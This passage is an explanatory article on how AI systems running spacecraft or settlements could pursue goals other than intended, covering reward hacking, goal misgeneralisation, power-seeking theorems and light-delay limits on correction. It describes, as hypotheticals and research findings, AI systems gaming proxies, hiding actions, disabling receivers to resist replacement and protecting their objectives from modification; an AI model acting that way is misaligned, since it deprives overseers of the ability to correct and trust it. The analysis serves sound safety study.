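# Misaligned transformative AI in space: how its goals could depart from human intentions, and what would limit correction

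## What the risk is and why space changes it

Misaligned transformative AI in space is a possible future in which very capable AI systems run spacecraft, factories or whole settlements beyond Earth and work towards something other than what people intended. This has not happened, but an ordinary spacecraft can show the basic problem. Suppose a space agency puts an orbiter around Mars to photograph dust storms as they form. The engineers have no formula for a useful storm picture, so they set the onboard software to increase something they can count, the number of sharp images sent home per day. Storms are hazy, so sharp pictures of them are rare, and over some weeks the software settles on pointing the camera at clear, empty plains. Nothing has broken and the daily count is high, but the agency gets almost none of the storm pictures it wanted.

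In this case the problem is easy to fix. Someone looks at the pictures, and engineers write a better measure and send a new program to Mars. But the same gap between measure and purpose could open in a system that runs a settlement's mines, power and air too far away for a fix to arrive in time, or in a system capable enough to block the fix.

### The basic terms

*Transformative AI* means AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did. A system that could design, build and run a lunar mining industry without human staff, and do comparable work across the economy on Earth, would qualify. *Misalignment* is an AI system's tendency to act on objectives that conflict with what its makers or users intended. The orbiter with its thousands of pictures of empty plains is a small example. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific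 survey with advisers from over 30 countries, defines misalignment in nearly the same way and describes two routes to it.

One reason an AI's goals can depart from human intentions is that people can seldom state what they want in a form that software can optimise. They instead supply a *proxy objective*, a measurable goal that stands in for what they want. *Specification gaming* is meeting the letter of an objective while defeating its purpose, and researchers call it *reward hacking* when the objective is a training reward or a test score. Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were correct, but no better at producing correct ones.

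The other route is *goal misgeneralisation*, in which a system learns a goal that fits its training situations but differs from the intended goal in new ones. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. A better measure of success would not have helped, because "get the coin" and "go to that spot" earned the same score during training. Only more varied training environments could have separated the two goals, and engineers have little information from which to build such environments for an asteroid or an unexplored planet.

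A civilisation's *trajectory* is its long-run course, including what it builds, who decides, and which values guide it. A decision to settle other stars only with machines would change humanity's trajectory. *Lock-in* is a state in which some feature of a civilisation becomes very hard or impossible to change. It would occur if machines spread through many star systems with one fixed rule for using what they find, and nobody could reach them to change it.

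Misalignment differs from malfunction, such as the orbiter's camera motor seizing, and from misuse, such as an intruder taking over the orbiter and jamming other spacecraft with its radio. A better motor would fix the malfunction, and guarding access would prevent the misuse. A misaligned orbiter has working parts and honest owners, so engineers who check only those will not find the problem.

Published classifications divide the risks differently. Bengio and colleagues classify loss of control under "malfunctions", separately from malicious use, while *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. The risks also interact. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. An AI system that reliably does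 what its owners intend is more useful to owners with bad intentions, so a settlement could solve misalignment completely and still come under a tyrant's rule.

### Active and passive loss of control

Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as one or more general-purpose AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". The previous edition, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), used the phrase "no clear path to regaining control". The newer wording separates two conditions that matter a good deal in space. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its classification on this distinction and treats the impossible cases as a form of lock-in, which would vary in severity but always last indefinitely.

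Both editions also distinguish active from passive loss of control. In the active kind, AI systems behave in ways that undermine human control. For example, a settlement's control system might hide its actions from its supervisors or disable the receiver through which they could replace it. In the passive kind, people hand over important decisions, and the systems' workings become too opaque, complex or fast for meaningful oversight. A Mars town's council could lose control this way even if it kept every legal power to override the life-support software and the software never resisted. It would be enough that no living resident understood the air system well enough to risk an override.

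Researchers have studied the two kinds very unevenly. The 2025 edition notes that active, unintended loss of control has received the most attention, and the 2026 edition mentions the passive kind in a footnote before setting it aside. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) also leaves it out. This gap matters for space because people there live inside a machine and depend on it from the first day.

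Bengio and colleagues list three conditions for active loss of control: AI systems must be able to undermine control, they must be inclined to do so, and people must deploy them where they have the opportunity. Opportunity depends on how critical the surrounding systems are, what resources the AI can reach, and what it is permitted to do. A habitat's air and power controller would be critical by its nature, and if it must respond within seconds, its operators have to grant the permissions in advance.

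Experts disagree widely on how likely this is. Some think outcomes as extreme as human extinction are plausible. Others argue that AI systems will never gain the necessary capabilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour and stop it. Space bears most directly on the monitoring argument, which holds only if whoever detects the behaviour can act in time.

### Four features of space that bear on correction

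*Light delay* is the time a signal takes to travel between two places at the speed of light. Better radio equipment cannot shorten it. The one-way figures below come from NASA's *What Is a Light-Day?*. Doubling them gives the shortest possible time between an event on the spacecraft and the arrival of a human response.

| Place | Signal one way | Report home and command back |
|---|---|---|
| Moon | 1.3 seconds | 2.6 seconds |
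| Mars | 3 to 22 minutes | 6 to 44 minutes |
| Neptune | 4 hours 10 minutes | 8 hours 20 minutes |
| Voyager 1, November 2026 | 24 hours | 48 hours |
| Proxima Centauri, the nearest star | 4.24 years | about 8.5 years |

A person on Earth can supervise a slow machine on the Moon with little trouble from the signal delay. At Mars, requiring a human to approve each decision can delay it by as much as 44 minutes, and a landing is over long before that, so operators delegate decisions to the machine. Wang (2025), in *Space AI*, a survey of the field, describes Mars rovers that assess hazards and steer for themselves because of the delay. Crowded orbits also push operators toward automation. Wang gives the example of Starlink satellites, which orbit so close to Earth that the delay hardly matters but still rely increasingly on automated collision avoidance.

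Delay would matter less if someone could go and fix the machine. Wang observes that most AI methods were developed on Earth, where engineers can count on access for maintenance and on frequent human oversight. NASA's Voyager 1, launched in 1977, is an example of a machine no one can reach. *Voyager 1 Engineers Analyze Data Issue, Ready to Confirm Light-day* (NASA, 2026) reports that on 14 November 2026, four days before the probe reached a distance of one light-day, its team learned that it had stopped sending science and engineering data. A carrier signal still arrived, with nothing encoded in it. *Light-day journey* (Foust, 2026) quotes the project manager, Suzanne Dodd, as saying at an event, "It takes two days to diagnose anything with a spacecraft."

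Voyager is also evidence that remote correction can work for decades. Engineers eventually corrected a similar fault that appeared in 2023, and in the summer of 2026 they found a way to keep the propellant from freezing while using less power. But every such repair depends on the spacecraft's own antenna and computer. Joe Westlake, who directs the NASA division that operates the probe, told Foust that the team will have "some real challenges" once it can no longer point Voyager back at Earth. This dependence would be more serious with a misaligned controller, because commands to correct the software would have to go through that same software. On Earth, people can walk into the building and cut the power as a last resort, but in deep space they would have to send another spacecraft.

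The third feature is the scale of the resources. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) puts the minimum energy needed to accelerate ten billion one-kilogram probes to 99% of the speed of light at less than a minute of the Sun's output. At that speed, the kinetic energy of a mass *m* is about 6.1 *mc*², or 5.5 × 10¹⁷ joules per kilogram. Ten billion probes therefore need 5.5 × 10²⁷ joules, and the Sun emits 3.8 × 10²⁶ joules every second, so they need about 14 seconds of its output. The real requirement would be much higher, because this figure assumes that somebody can capture all of the Sun's light, that the launcher wastes nothing, and that the probes need no energy to stop. Still, it suggests that energy would not limit an industry working on the scale of the solar system. An AI system in charge of such an industry could command far more machinery than the people trying to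 redirect it, which would make correction difficult.

Finally, some spacecraft cannot be recalled after launch. A mission to another star needs only information and enough equipment to start building on arrival, not a living crew. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that, because nothing travels faster than light, a first mover could begin settling space before others could intercept it. Even a correcting signal gains only slowly on a probe that travels nearly as fast. The orbiter's engineers could learn from their mistake and try again, but whoever launches such a probe has to get its objective right beforehand or build in a way for it to accept correction later.

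### Where the concern came from

Before anyone had flown in space, the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) that people who start a machine they cannot interrupt in time had better be sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want. Wiener was concerned with speed, and the paper's subtitle refers to learning machines that develop unforeseen strategies "at rates that baffle their programmers". In space, distance also prevents people from interrupting a machine in time, even when the machine is slow.

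Five years later, I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) described a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity, which later writers call *superintelligence*. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design even better machines. Good called the first such machine the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Gizmodo notes that people who quote the sentence often leave out this condition.

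*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) credits a 1988 argument by Albrecht with an early version of the worry that humans might become mere passengers in the conquest of space. Under longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should weigh heavily in present decisions, the outcome of space settlement matters a great deal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated in 2003 that each century of delay in colonising our local supercluster of galaxies forgoes the potential for about 10³⁸ human lives. Naudé (2023), in *Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence*, recounts this figure as a moral case for expansion. The estimate supports haste only if the resulting settlement is worth having. Bostrom's earlier definition of existential risk includes not only extinction but also events that "permanently and drastically curtail" the potential of intelligent life from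 Earth. A galaxy full of machines carrying out the wrong task would fit that definition.

In June 2023, Richards, Cernev and colleagues addressed engineering and alignment concerns together in *Safely advancing a spacefaring humanity with artificial intelligence*, which surveys uses of AI from telescopes to robot workforces on asteroids. They warn that aligning goals may become harder as space becomes commercial, and give the example of maintenance software that cuts costs by ignoring wear. They also warn that over-reliance on autonomous systems could delay the human response when a solar storm damages satellites or life support. They recommend matching the level of human intervention to the use, with firm limits wherever lives are at stake, but concede that oversight of increasingly complex AI is no "silver bullet". The paper is a perspective piece that reports no experiments, and its cases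 are illustrations.

### What kinds of evidence exist

Theory can show that trouble follows from certain assumptions about how an AI system chooses its actions, but not whether real systems satisfy those assumptions. Mathematical models of expansion calculate how far and how fast probes could spread, taking the probes' goal as given. Flight records come from real machines under real delays, but the software aboard has been far simpler than transformative AI. Studies of dependence cover people and institutions that rely on automation, nearly always on Earth and over years rather than generations. Scenarios and forecasts address the right period but rest on judgement. Legal and policy analysis can identify who would have the authority to order a correction, but not whether the order would work.

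Of the evidence on this question, experiments have the best-documented limits. Uuk and colleagues graded 19 studies of behaviours that could lead to loss of control, including deception and self-preservation, and judged the overall case "weakly plausible", which describes the strength and direction of the evidence, not a probability. No study scored high on external validity, the extent to which results carry over from the laboratory to real use. The assessment covers systems from mid-2025 or earlier and does not refute the theoretical arguments. Uuk and colleagues add that responsible researchers may never be able to test the most dangerous behaviours realistically. The same holds in space, because a realistic test of whether anyone could recall a misaligned, self-copying probe would require launching one.

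## Why pursuing a stated objective can defeat the intended one

Engineers can write a better measure of success for the Mars orbiter that photographs empty plains. Theorists have asked whether any measure simpler than the full intention is safe to optimise. Most of their results concern *reinforcement learning*, in which software tries out actions, receives a number called a reward, and shifts towards behaviour that earns more reward. A *policy* is a complete rule for choosing actions.

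### When a reward is hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of the problem. Let J₁(π) be the total reward that a policy π can expect to earn under one reward function, and J₂(π) the total under another. The two functions are *hackable*, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

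J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Switching from π to π′ raises J₁ and lowers J₂. If J₁ is the proxy and J₂ is the true reward, meaning what people want, the switch looks like an improvement but makes the outcome worse. If no such pair of policies exists, the functions are *unhackable*, and a change of policy that raises the proxy can never lower the true reward.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen for an owner who values all three equally. Rewarding it for the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, meaning that an outcome with a higher reward is never worse for the owner. Rewarding it for the attic alone is hackable, because a clean attic then scores higher than a clean bedroom and kitchen together. Small changes in what the owner wants can also matter. A reward that counts the rooms equally is unhackable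 if they are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, but hackable if the kitchen is worth 3, because it ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom (worth 2.5) above cleaning the kitchen.

The main theorem covers robots that can choose each action with some probability, so their policies form a continuous range. For these robots, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or gives them all the same score and so provides no guidance. This is because expected reward is a weighted sum, and so a linear function, of how often a policy takes each action in each situation. If two non-constant linear functions rank policies differently, some change in policy raises one and lowers the other. Such changes exist even among policies that already score well on the proxy, so considering only those policies does not make the proxy unhackable.

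When the list of policies is finite, some useful unhackable proxy nearly always exists. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a condition in the theorem for finite lists and extends the impossibility result to agents that rely on an inaccurate model of their surroundings. These agents have no equivalent guarantee for finite lists. This is discouraging for the use of machines on unexplored planets, where their models are bound to contain errors.

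This definition is very strict, however. One badly ranked pair of policies makes a proxy hackable, even if no learning process would ever find it. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". Laidlaw and colleagues proposed a looser test in 2024, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under a reference policy, such as the operators' present practice. Hacking occurs if the policy with the best proxy score earns less true reward than the reference policy did. This comparison is more useful for a settlement deciding whether to hand its air system to software.

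### What happens to things the objective leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) offers a mechanism by which a proxy could go wrong in practice. In the model, the world has *L* attributes that people value, and true utility *U* rises with each of them. A resource constraint prevents all the attributes from being high at once, and each has a floor below which it cannot fall. A human gives a robot a proxy that includes only *J* of the *L* attributes, and the robot keeps raising the proxy as far as the constraint allows.

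If the robot settles in a final state, every unnamed attribute is at its floor. If one were still above its floor, the robot could lower it slightly and spend the freed resources on a named attribute. That would raise the proxy, so the state would not be final. The robot needs no hostility to do this, since the unnamed attributes hold resources it can use to raise the proxy.

This can still leave people better off if the named attributes matter most and the floors are not too low. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that a loss is certain if pushing any attribute far enough leads to a world that is either impossible or bad, and at least one unnamed attribute can fall low enough. The first condition holds, for instance, when each further gain in an attribute is worth less or takes more resources than the last. For any level of utility, including the starting level, a low enough floor then guarantees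 that the robot leaves utility at or below that level. In their example, a video site has four valued attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being. Whichever two they named in the proxy, true utility eventually fell below its starting point.

### A worked example: maintenance without wear

The cost-cutting maintenance software that Richards and colleagues imagine has the same structure. The software also has a target for the number of launches. Richards and colleagues compare the danger to space tourists with the failed O-ring seals that led to the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. The invented numbers below show how such a failure could happen.

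A launch company's ground crew has 2,400 working days a year. Each launch takes 60 of those days for preparation, plus however many the software schedules for inspecting rockets and replacing worn parts. A launch earns $10 million, and each inspection day uses $50,000 worth of parts. The software's score is launch income minus the cost of parts. The company also wants to avoid losing a rocket with passengers aboard, which it counts as a $1 billion harm, but the score doesn't include this.

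| Inspection days per launch | Launches a year | Chance of loss per launch | Software's score | Expected harm | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 20 | 0.1% | 140 | 20 | 120 |
| 40 | 24 | 0.2% | 192 | 48 | 144 |
| 20 | 30 | 1% | 270 | 300 | −30 |
| 0 | 40 | 5% | 400 | 2,000 | −1,600 |

The score rises with every cut in inspections. Cutting them from 60 days to 40 also raises the true value, so a manager who checked at that point would have good reason to trust the software. Cutting them from 60 days to 20 nearly doubles the score but makes the true value negative, which is an example of hackability. If no one intervenes, the software goes on to schedule no inspections, because the crew could spend each inspection day preparing another launch.

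Whether the company ends up worse off than it began depends on how dangerous an uninspected rocket is. If the chance of loss per launch were only 0.2%, the expected harm would be $80 million and the true value $320 million, well above the starting point. The break-even chance is 0.7%. In the model, this danger determines how low the floor lies, and the software's score contains no information about it.

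### Limiting impact and revising the objective

One of the two remedies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse is to forbid the robot to change any attribute its objective doesn't name. The launch software could then look for savings in preparation but would have to keep the equipment in its present condition. With everything else held fixed, a suitable proxy changes exactly as true utility does, so improving the proxy also improves true utility. This remedy is difficult to apply because the robot must avoid affecting a large set of attributes that nobody has listed. A rough limit on side effects might be enough for a mine on a lifeless asteroid, but an adequate one would be much harder to define for a habitat, where the air, water, heat and power systems affect one another.

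The other remedy is to keep revising the proxy. At regular intervals, the human checks the state of the world and sends a new proxy, keeps the old one, or switches the robot off. Revision alone is not safe, because a sufficiently wasteful robot could do enormous damage for a tiny gain before the first review. Switching such a robot off immediately gives the best guaranteed result. The paper therefore assumes an efficient robot, one that sacrifices attributes missing from the proxy only as far as this improves the attributes the proxy includes.

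If the robot is efficient, the human can give it a proxy made up of the attributes that currently add the most utility for the resources they use. Near the current state, any gain in this proxy is a gain in true utility, but further away the attributes' order of importance changes. In the launch example, more launches matter most while rockets are in good condition, and inspections matter most once the rockets are worn. The human has to send a new proxy before the order changes, so the robot must not change the world faster than people can respond. If it changes the world at a rate of at most ε and the time between reviews is δ, the world can move at most εδ between reviews, and that distance must be within the safe range.

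Space makes this condition harder to meet. In the model, the human sees the present state of the world and the robot receives the new proxy immediately. With light delay, any response takes at least a signal's round trip, which is about 100,000 times longer for Proxima Centauri than for Mars at its farthest. If the safe range is the same size in both places, a system at Proxima Centauri supervised from Earth would have to change its surroundings more slowly than one on Mars by the same factor. An operator who wanted faster growth would have to give up the guarantee.

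People living beside the machine could avoid the delay, but they would still have to notice the problem. In the launch example, with 20 inspection days and a 1% chance of loss per launch, a year of 30 launches has about a 74% chance of passing without an accident. Managers who waited for a crash would usually see a year of record income and no reason to intervene. Repeated revision requires people who can observe the neglected attribute, here the wear on the parts, and understand what it means.

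Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a robot under both remedies would reach the best possible state if all the assumptions behind both hold. They also note that revising the robot's objective works only if the robot does not hinder the human's attempts to change it.

### Why different goals favour the same means

According to a long-standing argument, a capable system would have a reason to hinder people trying to correct it. Dung (2023), in *Current cases of AI misalignment and their implications for future risks*, states this as the *instrumental convergence thesis*, that some goals, such as staying in operation and gathering resources, are useful steps towards a wide range of final goals. A system that maps asteroids and one that grows food on Mars have very different tasks, but both can do more with extra power and machinery, and neither can do anything once someone has switched it off.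 Both therefore have a reason to gather resources and stay in operation, even if they have no desire for wealth or fear of death.

The argument also applies to correction. If an engineer replaces the mapping system's objective, the system is less likely to finish the map, so a system that chose actions only by their effect on the map would count the replacement as a loss. *Paper on the Basic AI Drives* (2007), which summarises work by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, makes this point and holds that almost all self-improving systems will protect their objectives from modification. Writers on the subject usually pair instrumental convergence with the *orthogonality thesis*, the claim that nearly any level of intelligence can be combined with nearly any final goal. If both are true, greater intelligence alone would not make a system's goals safer, and it would make the system better at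 securing the means to achieve them.

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) presents a model relevant to space, in which the universe is divided into regions. An agent can act in each region, and its utility is the sum of how much it values each region's final state. Some actions consume resources and others produce them. Suppose one region's state doesn't affect the agent's utility. If the agent can extract resources there without a lasting loss of resources, and can use them to achieve a better result elsewhere than it otherwise could, then every optimal strategy extracts them. This still holds if the agent places some value on the region, as long as the gain elsewhere exceeds the loss there.

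In a toy model, each region is a row of bits. The agent can destroy a bit to gain a unit of energy or spend a unit to flip a bit, and it wants as many ones as possible in the regions it values. If enough zeros there need flipping, it destroys all but at most one bit in each region it does not value. The model can represent space travel as an ability the agent must first acquire. This ability is worth acquiring for many different goals, including ones unrelated to space, because each new region is a place to pursue the goal or a source of material for pursuing it elsewhere.

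Space contains far more energy and matter than Earth does, but Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that this abundance would not be enough to make a powerful system leave people alone. The system would spare the inhabited region only if taking its resources used up more than it gained, and every square metre of land on Earth receives about ten million joules of sunlight a day. By the same reasoning, the system would trade with people only while trade gained it more than force would, which depends on how powerful it was compared with everyone else. These conclusions apply to an agent that finds the best strategy available. Benson-Tilsen and Soares say their model is not suited to predicting when a system with limited knowledge and computing power would begin to act this way.

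In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow uses decision theory to test the instrumental convergence thesis, asking what a rational agent would tend to choose if its desires were selected at random. He finds biases, including towards choices that leave less to chance and towards preserving present desires. But in his analysis, random desires alone do not make an agent more likely than not to favour surviving or gathering resources. One reply is that instrumental convergence concerns sequences of choices, in which an early action puts the agent in a better position later, so a model can test it only if it includes such actions. Of the biases Gallow finds, the one towards preserving desires bears most directly on whether people could give a system a new objective.

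A proxy can also directly reward a means to the goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) examines a small environment in which an agent receives a large reward *M* for reaching the real goal, then spends a very long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. The designers' proxy matches the true reward except that it also gives *M*/20 for being at an intermediate step. An agent that maximises its average proxy reward stays at the intermediate step permanently, because a small reward at every moment adds up to more than a large reward at long intervals. A settlement's construction system could likewise stockpile fuel indefinitely without building any habitats, if its score gave a little credit for stored fuel and much more for finished habitats.

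### The power-seeking theorems

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned part of the instrumental convergence argument into theorems. They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. For a state *s* and a range of possible reward functions *R*, it is

POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × the average over *R* of [V*(*s*, γ) − R(*s*)].

Here V* is the most reward the agent can collect starting from *s*, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards. The formula subtracts R(*s*), the reward for already being in *s*, because the agent has no control over it. The factor in front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. An agent in a state that leads to many others can usually do well whatever its goal turns out to be, so its power is high, while a permanently shut-down machine has no choices left.

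A small example shows why this matters for shutdown. Suppose a probe can end its mission shut down, in lunar orbit or in Mars orbit, and a reward function assigns these outcomes the values 10, 5 and 0 in some order. Shutdown is best in two of the six possible orders, and continued operation is best in the other four. If there were 99 ways to continue and one way to shut down, and no two outcomes had the same value, shutdown would be best in only one of every hundred orders. The theorems extend this count to sequences of actions. If an agent maximises its long-run average reward and could remain in other states instead of shutting down, then for any reward function, at least as many ways of rearranging the rewards favour those other states as favour shutdown.

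The assumptions are demanding. The environment has a finite number of states, the agent always knows which one it is in, and it follows an exactly optimal policy. The environment must also have a kind of symmetry, in which the larger set of options contains a copy of the smaller one. Turner and colleagues point out that agents in most real tasks lack full knowledge of their state and that trained policies are rarely optimal, though they expect the main conclusions to carry over. Keeping options open may also harm nobody, as with a probe on an empty moon, and Turner and colleagues say that nobody yet understands formally when such policies take power away from other agents.

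*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the assumption of optimality and requires only that a decision process be *retargetable*. A process is retargetable if, whenever one setting of its parameters leads to an outcome in a small set, several rearrangements of that setting lead to outcomes in a larger set. If there are always *n* such rearrangements, and they do not overlap, then at least *n* times as many settings lead to the larger set as to the smaller one. Some simple learning algorithms are retargetable, but a rule that always takes the same action is not.

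Turner and Tadepalli's main illustration is the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which an early learning algorithm called DQN never got out of the first room under any of the reward functions they considered. DQN was too weak to reach outcomes beyond that room, so it could not be retargeted towards them. They speculate that more capable training methods will be more retargetable, so the tendency to seek power will grow with skill. If they are right, a weak system's good behaviour in orbit would be poor evidence of how a stronger successor would behave.

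### Whether trained systems fit the theory

"Most" in these theorems means most reshufflings of a reward function, all weighted equally, but engineers do not choose rewards at random. They test rewards and reject those that lead to obviously bad behaviour, so the ones they use could be very unusual. Turner and colleagues raise this point and answer that it may be hard to find reward functions that do not encourage harmful power-seeking. That worry is reasonable, but it is a conjecture and not part of the proof. The theorems provide no estimate of how often a careful design team would fail.

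A deeper objection is that trained systems may not maximise anything. Reward adjusts a neural network during training, but Turner and Tadepalli note that the resulting system need not pursue reward in new situations. It could end up with a collection of habits that worked in training. This seriously weakens the claim that an agent would strip every region it can reach, since that claim depends on a persistent search for the best strategy. The argument about neglected attributes is much less affected, because Skalse and colleagues use "optimising" to mean any search that tends to move towards higher proxy reward, even if it never finds the best policy. The launch software would do harm merely through a habit of shortening inspections whenever its score went up. Misalignment also does not require an explicit inner goal. On Dung's account, a system has a goal if attributing that goal to it helps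 people predict its behaviour.

Current AI models also understand ordinary intentions well. A language model asked to reduce maintenance costs can explain that inspections protect passengers, even if nobody mentioned passengers. This undercuts the assumption that a system can consider only the attributes listed in its objective. The usual reply is that a system can understand what people want without being motivated to do it. Dung gives the example of a chess program that loses because it plays badly, which shows a lack of ability and not misalignment. Conversely, a system may be able to work out what people want and still act on something else. If a company then trains its model on launches and savings, the training favours schedules that score well, even if the model can explain the risk to passengers. Capable models that understand their instructions do sometimes game their tests, so the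 difference between understanding and motivation matters in practice. Understanding intentions still makes crude failures less likely when a system acts on that understanding, but it offers less protection when operators train the system heavily on a number.

Theory is enough to show that a proxy that matches people's wishes in early tests may still fail under further optimisation, and that a system that is indifferent to people may not leave them alone. It does not show how likely or how severe such failures would be in real systems. Skalse and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had rigorously established the claim that power-seeking makes even slight errors in a reward potentially catastrophic. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* has since proved that a slight error can cause severe misalignment in one constructed environment. To apply these findings to a lunar mine, engineers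 would need to measure how the trained system behaves when its score and their intentions diverge, how far conditions can change between reviews, and whether the system accepts a new objective.

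## Models of expansion: when a wrong goal becomes permanent

Whether a system would accept a new objective matters only while somebody can still send it one. Models of space expansion help estimate how long that would be. These models take the machines' goal as given, so their figures apply whether or not the machines do what people want.

### From one solar array to other galaxies

Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, asked whether a civilisation like ours could start to settle every galaxy it could ever reach. They wanted to sharpen the Fermi paradox, the contrast between how likely alien intelligence seems and the absence of any sign of it. They looked for designs that known physics allows and that people could plausibly build within a few millennia. They assumed that people will learn to do whatever nature does, including making things that reproduce and think, and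 that machines will be able to do any task that people can.

The plan begins with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. The panels power machines that mine the planet and throw the material into orbit, where factories turn it into solar collectors. The collectors beam energy back to Mercury, which speeds up the mining. The result is a *Dyson swarm*, a cloud of separate collectors around the Sun that captures much of its light. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that a third of the captured sunlight becomes useful energy, a tenth of that energy goes into lifting material off the planet, half the material is suitable for collectors, and turning rock into a working collector takes five years. Under these assumptions, the machines dismantle Mercury completely in 31 years and 85 days, removing most of its mass in the last four years.

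The five-year processing delay limits how fast the swarm grows. In under three days, a square metre of collector supplies enough energy to lift the material for another square metre, but that material then takes five years to process. Once the growth rate is steady, these assumptions imply that the swarm doubles about every eight and a half months. With one year of processing, it would double about every ten weeks.

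When an industry grows by doubling, its starting size has little effect on how long it takes to reach a given mass. Suppose an industry grows from 10⁹ kilograms (a million tonnes) to 10²³ kilograms, a little under a third of Mercury's mass. That is a factor of 10¹⁴, or about 46.5 doublings, which would take just under four years at one doubling a month and about 46 years at one a year. An industry that started a thousand times smaller would need only ten more doublings. The doubling time is a guess, since nobody has built a factory that copies itself. Waste heat or a shortage of one material could also slow the growth long before the industry reached that mass.

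In Armstrong and Sandberg's model, the completed swarm supplies the energy to launch *self-replicating probes*, spacecraft that build copies of themselves from material they find. Fixed launchers in space accelerate the probes, which carry only the fuel they need to stop. Each probe's payload, including its AI and manipulator arms, weighs 30 grams. They think this is reasonable because an acorn weighing about a gram can build an oak. Their upper limit is 500 tonnes, from a cautious design published in 1980. The table gives the launch mass for the 30-gram payload and the time a complete swarm would need to launch all the probes.

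| Braking rocket | Launch mass | Speed (share of light speed) | Galaxies in reach | Launch time, 30 grams | Launch time, 500 tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 35 tonnes | 50% | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Fusion | 15 tonnes | 80% | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 5 kilograms | 99% | 4.13 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |

Both launch times are short on a cosmic scale, but they differ in how long they give people to correct a mistake. Launches spread over thousands of years would give many generations the chance to notice a mistake and stop. If the launches took hours, an operator who found a software error the next morning would already have sent it towards four billion galaxies. The launch time depends on the payload's mass, and 30 grams may be optimistic for a long time. *Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel* (Hein and Baxter,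 2018) estimates that a spacecraft with about the computing power of a human brain would weigh dozens to hundreds of tonnes in the 2050s.

Armstrong and Sandberg regard the efficiency of the rockets and the amount of dust between galaxies as the weakest parts of the design. At these speeds a speck of dust can destroy a probe, so the fastest version of the design sends 40 to each galaxy. If there were ten times as many large grains as they assume, it would be hard to get beyond our local group of galaxies.

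### The value of a head start

Jordan Stone, who writes on space governance, worries that one superpower could gain the ability to expand to other stars while everyone else on Earth has very little say. Stone divides the competition for the long-term future into three stages: control of Earth through AI or self-replicating machines, control of the Solar System through a Dyson swarm, and control of the galaxy. Stone roughly estimates that the first stage determines about 70% of the outcome, the second about 30%, and the third almost none. Whoever controlled the Sun's energy could prevent everyone else from launching anything to other stars.

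Stone argues that a small head start could decide the second stage. In Stone's version of the Mercury model, the first mover has about five times as much energy as its rival near the end of construction. Catching up becomes more expensive every year. If the first mover spent $500 million on its first collectors, its collector area would grow about 80-fold in four years, and a rival would then need $40 billion to match it. Stone adds that each side could shade the other's collectors by building closer to the Sun, which would make it hard to share the Sun peacefully.

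Whether a small lead matters depends on construction speed, measured here by doubling time. With one doubling a year, a one-year lead makes the first mover twice as large as its rival. The same lead makes it 2.7 times as large at the rate implied by Armstrong and Sandberg's assumptions, and 4,096 times as large with one doubling a month.

Critics have attacked this part of Stone's argument. Stone expected a full swarm to take between 20 and 60 years but, when a reader asked why, conceded that the range was a subjective opinion. It rested mainly on Stone's own unpublished modelling. Another critic pointed out that most of the necessary technology does not exist, and that a research effort larger than the Apollo programme could develop it sooner but could hardly remain secret.

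A different reply is that growth on Earth may decide the outcome first. Any power that could build self-replicating industry in space could presumably also build it on the ground, where it may be able to grow enough to give the leader a decisive advantage. Rivals with the same technology would also have good reason to start at once, so the leader might never get a full year ahead. Stone accepts that the second stage may not matter much.

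Stone is mainly concerned with people who seize power, but the arithmetic is the same whoever directs the machines. A misaligned system in charge of a mining company would inherit the company's lead. Its supervisors could easily misjudge how much time they had. At the growth rate in the Mercury model, the machines have removed only about one part in 20,000 of the planet ten years before they finish. A supervisor who judged progress by the mass removed would think the project had barely begun, when two-thirds of the time had already passed.

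### When a correction can still arrive

Once a probe has left, distance limits correction as well as growth. Suppose a probe leaves at speed *v*, and *T* years later its makers discover a mistake and send a correction by radio at the speed of light, *c*. At *t* years after launch the probe has travelled a distance *vt* and the signal *c*(*t* − *T*). Setting these equal gives the time at which the signal catches the probe:

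*t* = *T* / (1 − *v*/*c*).

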